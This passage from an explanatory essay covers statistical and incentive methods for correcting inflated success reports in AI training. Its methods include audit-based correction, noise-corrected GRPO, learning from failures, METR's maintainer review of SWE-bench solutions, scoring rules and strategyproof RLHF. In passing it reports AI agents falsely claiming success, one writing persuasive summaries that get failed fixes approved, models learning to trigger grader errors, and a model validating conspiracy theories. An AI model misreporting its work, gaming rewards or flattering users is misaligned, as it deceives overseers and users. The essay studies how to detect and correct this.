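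Suppose the shop has 10,000 reports with an average of 0.80. It picks 400 at random, asks the bank about each refund, and finds 120 false successes and no false failures. The average error is 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30, so the estimated success rate is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

The uncertainty comes partly from the audits and partly from the reports:

standard error = √(variance of the errors ÷ number of audits + variance of the reports ÷ number of reports)

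Here the standard error is √(0.21 ÷ 400 + 0.16 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.023. If the shop used only the true outcomes of the 400 audited tickets, it would be √(0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.025. The 10,000 reports therefore add very little precision, about as much as another 60 audits would.

More accurate reports would add far more precision. If the audit had found only 20 false successes and the reports had averaged 0.55, the estimate would still be 0.50, but its standard error would be 0.012. Without the reports, it would take about 1,700 audits to reach that standard error.

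Very poor reports can make the estimate less precise than one based on audits alone. The desktop agent in the last section claimed success almost as often when it failed as when it succeeded. If a developer audited a random sample of its tasks and used this method, the standard error would be about 20% larger than if the developer had ignored the agent's claims.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the reports a weight, λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the method above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the reports. The best value, which is determined from the data, is close to zero for the desktop agent and about 0.6 for the shop, where it lowers the standard error from 0.023 to 0.022. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating AI output, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions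 are biased.

Correcting each action separately takes many more audits. If the shop divided its 400 audits equally among 20 kinds of reply, each would get 20. For a reply that works half the time, the standard error from the audits alone would then be about 0.11, too large to reliably distinguish a reply that works 60% of the time from one that works 40% of the time. A shop with a limited budget may do better to audit only the few kinds of reply that training is increasing fastest.

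### Putting the correction into training

A learner trains on individual rewards, so correcting the average isn't enough. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reported reward *r* with

(*r* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

With a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the corrected reward is 1.17 for a reported success and −0.5 for a reported failure. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a real success and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for a real failure. Individual rewards are still wrong, but their errors cancel over many attempts.

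The experiments used a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction stretches the gap between any two rewards by the same factor, 1 ÷ *J*. This changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model, but not which reply scores higher. Dividing every reward by *J* shifts that balance as much as multiplying β by *J* would, which makes up for the errors weakening the signal. Ordinary GRPO would cancel the correction when it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

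Tests of the method used existing reward models as the source of faulty labels. The table gives results for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Task | Reward model's false-positive and false-negative rates | Model in training | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22%, 32% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics | 22%, 32% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
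| Mathematics | 2%, 39% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | 2%, 39% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Programming | 53%, 23% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Programming | 53%, 23% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but only slightly on programming, where the labels were worst. The error rates may also have been inaccurate. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them on a fifth of the data, where they created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to them. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

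Removing errors probably explains only part of the improvement. In one test with deliberately added errors, the Llama model scored 71.0% with the correction, but only 65.7% when trained on perfect labels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps the model do well on new problems.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, worked on the opposite error, in which a checker rejects correct answers, such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3. One of their corrections needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the team updated that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. The correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false rejections depended on the answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8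 points with real verifiers. Developers with inflated labels could adapt the procedure by rechecking a tenth of their reported successes throughout training.

These corrections assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys break that assumption, and Cai's correction failed on them even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the model can learn to trigger.

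Reward errors still need correcting even when more computing power is available. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models and let the models make more attempts at each question. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

### Learning only from reported failures

A pilot who wants a victory has little reason to report a hit as a miss, so his reports of failure deserve more trust than his claims of success. Failures also deserve more trust than passes in many automatic checks. If a test is sound, a program that fails it is certainly wrong, but a program that passes may still have a fault that no test covers.

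In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one set of programming problems, 21% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, and on another set 65% were. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

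The method makes failed replies less likely but never directly rewards a passing one. Penalizing failures alone could move the model from one bad answer to another, so the penalty is stronger when more replies to the same prompt have passed, and zero when none have. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged across five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Learning only from failures |
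|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

The improvement is consistent, but solving a problem once in 16 tries is less useful to a customer than getting it right the first time. The method also needs many reported failures, so it would learn nothing from the desktop agent, which never reported one, and little from an operator who marks nearly every ticket "solved".

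### Audits that don't match the reports

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the audited reports are typical of the rest. If operators could choose which 400 tickets to submit for audit, they might choose ones where the customer had confirmed the refund. The audit might then find only 20 false successes, and the estimate would be 0.75 when the true value was 0.50. The Butt Report, in effect an audit of British bomber crews, ran into this problem when officers disagreed about whether the cameras had gone to the best crews or the worst.

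The shop can audit some tickets more often than others as long as it knows the probability of choosing each one. If it checks every complaint and a random 2% of the other tickets, each ticket in that 2% should count 50 times in the average.

Random selection isn't always best for training, however. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority answers and researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented training from collapsing when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. A developer may therefore need random audits to measure the error and targeted audits to repair the training data.

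An audit also goes out of date as the policy changes. In the last section's example, developers at first approved 20% of the coding agent's failures and 95% of its real fixes. Once it wrote convincing summaries, they approved 82.5% of its work. Applying the old error rates gives

(0.825 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.83

The agent still fixes only half of the faults, so the corrected figure is slightly worse than the raw one.

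A grader's error rate can change a lot as the model it grades changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, which involved no training, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. In another, a model trained on the verdicts of a weak medical judge, and the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

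Frequent audits help, but may not be enough against an error that the model can trigger. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, models that would otherwise have stopped improving kept improving, but more slowly. Preventing a collapse required the verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Repairing the check may take fewer resources. In a study of leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes.

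### When the truth is another proxy

The correction can only be as good as the record it is based on. Developers often treat hidden tests as the true measure of whether a program works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how closely the results of those tests match the judgments of software maintainers.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from public software projects, and it scores an AI's solution by running tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them who had written each one, and decide whether they would accept the code.

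The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This is the correction formula with a false-positive rate of 0 and a false-negative rate of 32%. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad solution and that they wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code.

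Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

Some of the rejected code failed to solve the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A company that needs a quick fix might accept untidy code that volunteers maintaining a project for years might reject. The false-positive rate of the tests therefore depends on what the user counts as success.

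The study covers only three projects, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have far surpassed, so the share that maintainers would reject today may be quite different.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in one.

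A developer who audits an agent's claims against such tests will learn how often the agent passes them. If the corrected pass rate is 60% and maintainers would reject half of what passes, they would accept only 30% of the work.

### Penalties for false claims

Random audits can also discourage lying. Suppose an operator gains *g* by falsely marking a ticket "solved", and the shop audits a share *q* of all such marks. An operator whose false claim comes to light loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. A deliberate lie then earns, on average,

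(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*

This is negative when *q* is greater than *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*). If a false claim gains $1 and the penalty is $20, the shop has to audit more than 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, of the marks. The 400 audits in the earlier example cover only 4%, so the shop would have to audit more or raise the penalty above $24.

This calculation applies to an operator who knows that the claim is false. Many operators will merely have doubts. If an operator thinks there is a probability *s* that the problem is solved, the penalty applies only in the remaining cases, and marking the ticket "solved" earns

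*g* − (1 − *s*)*q*(*g* + *F*)

At an audit rate of 4.8%, the expected gain from claiming success is positive whenever *s* is above zero, so an operator still benefits on average from claiming success on a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of being solved. To make claiming unprofitable below a 50% chance, the shop has to audit 9.5% of marks, about twice as many.

Neither rate corrects honest mistakes, because the crews who were certain they had bombed Mannheim in 1942 would have expected to pass any audit. But audits can show such people that they are wrong, and they may learn from it.

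Large penalties can also do harm. If the shop can't tell a lie from a mistake, cautious operators may protect themselves by leaving solved tickets open or avoiding difficult customers. That lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. The auditor must also have no stake in the result. In Vietnam, the headquarters that received the body counts was also pressing for high numbers, so it had little reason to punish inflated ones.

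### Paying for honest probabilities

An operator who can choose only "solved" or "not solved" has no way to express doubt. The shop could instead ask for a probability and pay according to a *proper scoring rule*, under which reporters expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe. One such rule pays

1 − (*y* − *r*)²

where *r* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the problem turns out to be solved and 0 if not. The table shows what an operator who believes the chance is 60% can expect.

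| Stated probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.76 |
| 90% | $0.67 |
| 100% | $0.60 |

For an operator whose real belief is *s*, the expected payment is 1 − *s*(1 − *s*) − (*r* − *s*)². Only the last term depends on the operator's report *r*, so the expected payment is highest when *r* = *s*.

The shop can avoid checking every outcome by auditing tickets at random, paying only for those it audits, and multiplying the payment to make up for the rest. At an audit rate of 4%, it would pay 25 times as much for each audited ticket.

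Other incentives can distort an operator's reports even under a scoring rule. Suppose the shop multiplies the payment by *K*, but a manager who likes good news gives the operator a bonus of *g* × *r*. The operator then earns most by stating *s* + *g*/(2*K*). With a $1 bonus and *K* = $5, every report is ten points too high. This is less harmful than it sounds, because the order of the reports stays the same, except among those that reach 100%.

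Scoring rules reward operators for reporting what they believe, which may still be wrong. But an operator who keeps stating a 90% chance of success and succeeds only 60% of the time will keep losing money, which gives them a reason to become more careful.

### Paying raters who agree

Sometimes a report can never be checked against the truth, for example when raters judge which of two explanations is clearer. *Peer prediction* pays raters based on how their answers compare with one another's.

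One way to reward two raters for honest answers is to pay $1 when they agree about the same ticket and take away $1 when one rater's answer about that ticket matches the other's answer about a different ticket, so they gain only if their agreement depends on the ticket. This works better than paying $1 for every agreement, which they could earn each time by always answering "solved".

Suppose 60% of tickets are solved and each rater independently judges 80% of them correctly. Half of the replies are long, and length is unrelated to whether they worked.

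| What both raters do | Agreement on the same ticket | Agreement across different tickets | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 51% | $0.17 |
| Always answer "solved" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Answer "solved" if the reply is long | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

If one rater is honest, the other also does best by being honest. A rater who alone switches to judging by length earns nothing on average. But if both raters switch, they earn nearly three times as much as honest raters.

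Pairing raters at random and keeping their identities secret makes it harder for them to conspire, but they can still independently take the same shortcut. Occasional audits would catch this if the correct answers can be determined.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Payment may not matter to raters who care about how the finished model behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for training methods that give such raters no reason to misreport. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the other raters do.

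Existing methods fail this test. In an example adapted from the paper, two raters judge two styles of reply. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. A method that adds up the raters' values ranks A above B, by 1 to 0.75.

Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Style A appears worth nothing to this rater, so its total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the second rater's falls to zero. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater among many can make the policy almost worthless to the group.

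Preventing this completely can make the result much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value in the worst case.

The proof uses a theorem about voting. With three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must obey a single voter, ignore all but two of the options, or pick at random among rules of those kinds. If the method obeys one of ten raters, it may choose a policy that the other nine consider worthless over a compromise that all ten like nearly as much as their favourite.

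The paper's own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It first uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature of a reply, such as brevity. It then takes the median of the raters' values for each feature. Finally, it allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable values that fit the data.

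Using the median instead of the average limits how much an exaggerated score can change the result. In the earlier example of ten raters scoring a reply, the tenth raised the average by reporting 10 instead of 7, but the median would be 5 either way. The drawback is that the median is also unaffected by the tenth rater's honest opinion.

What a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons from each rater. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The result depends on several assumptions:

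- Each rater's values are a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.
- The policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.
- The comparisons cover the whole range of policies that training could produce, including bad ones.

Real language models probably break the second assumption often, because a briefer reply usually has less room for warmth or detail.

With honest raters, the loss of quality has two parts, which scale roughly as √(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*). Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first part and quadruples the second. Keeping the second part from growing would require 16 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 64 times as many in total.

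A strategyproof method also does nothing about sincere preferences for the wrong thing. If most raters honestly prefer flattery, the median rater does too.

### Later ratings and separate raters

Instead of rewarding honesty, the shop can get better reports simply by asking for ratings later, when the customer knows whether the refund arrived. Cursor does something similar when it measures whether an edit stays in the user's code. But training has to wait for delayed ratings, and fewer customers will reply. Those who do may be unusually angry or satisfied, so their answers need correcting too. Delay also doesn't help when the advice has changed what the user believes, as with the people whose conspiracy theories Claude had validated.

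The shop can also have someone who gains nothing from the result judge it. For a coding agent, that person or model should inspect the code before reading the agent's summary. Using a separate judge removes the reporter's interest but gives no one more information about the result, so the judge in Park and Choi's pilot still accepted many useless edits when success depended on hidden users.

| Remedy | Cause of inflation it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves |
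|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with correction | Any, if the audit can establish the truth | Checking hundreds of outcomes for each kind of action | Individual false reports |
| Penalties | Deliberate lying | Audits, and excessive caution | Sincere mistakes |
| Scoring rules | Hidden doubt and careless confidence | Audits and payments | Errors the reporter never learns about |
| Peer prediction | Careless or dishonest rating where no truth is available | Several raters for each item | Collusion and shared bias |
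| Strategyproof training | Raters trying to steer the model | Many more comparisons, and some loss of quality | Sincere but mistaken preferences |
| Delayed ratings | Judging before the result is visible | Time and missing replies | Lasting false beliefs |
| Separate raters | A personal stake, or a persuasive summary | A second judgment | A poor view of the outcome |

Random audits are the best place to start when someone can establish the truth, because the same checks can supply the error rates, the threat of a penalty and the outcomes that a scoring rule needs. The shop can ask the bank about 400 refunds at modest expense, but there may be nobody who can check whether advice about a marriage or a career worked.
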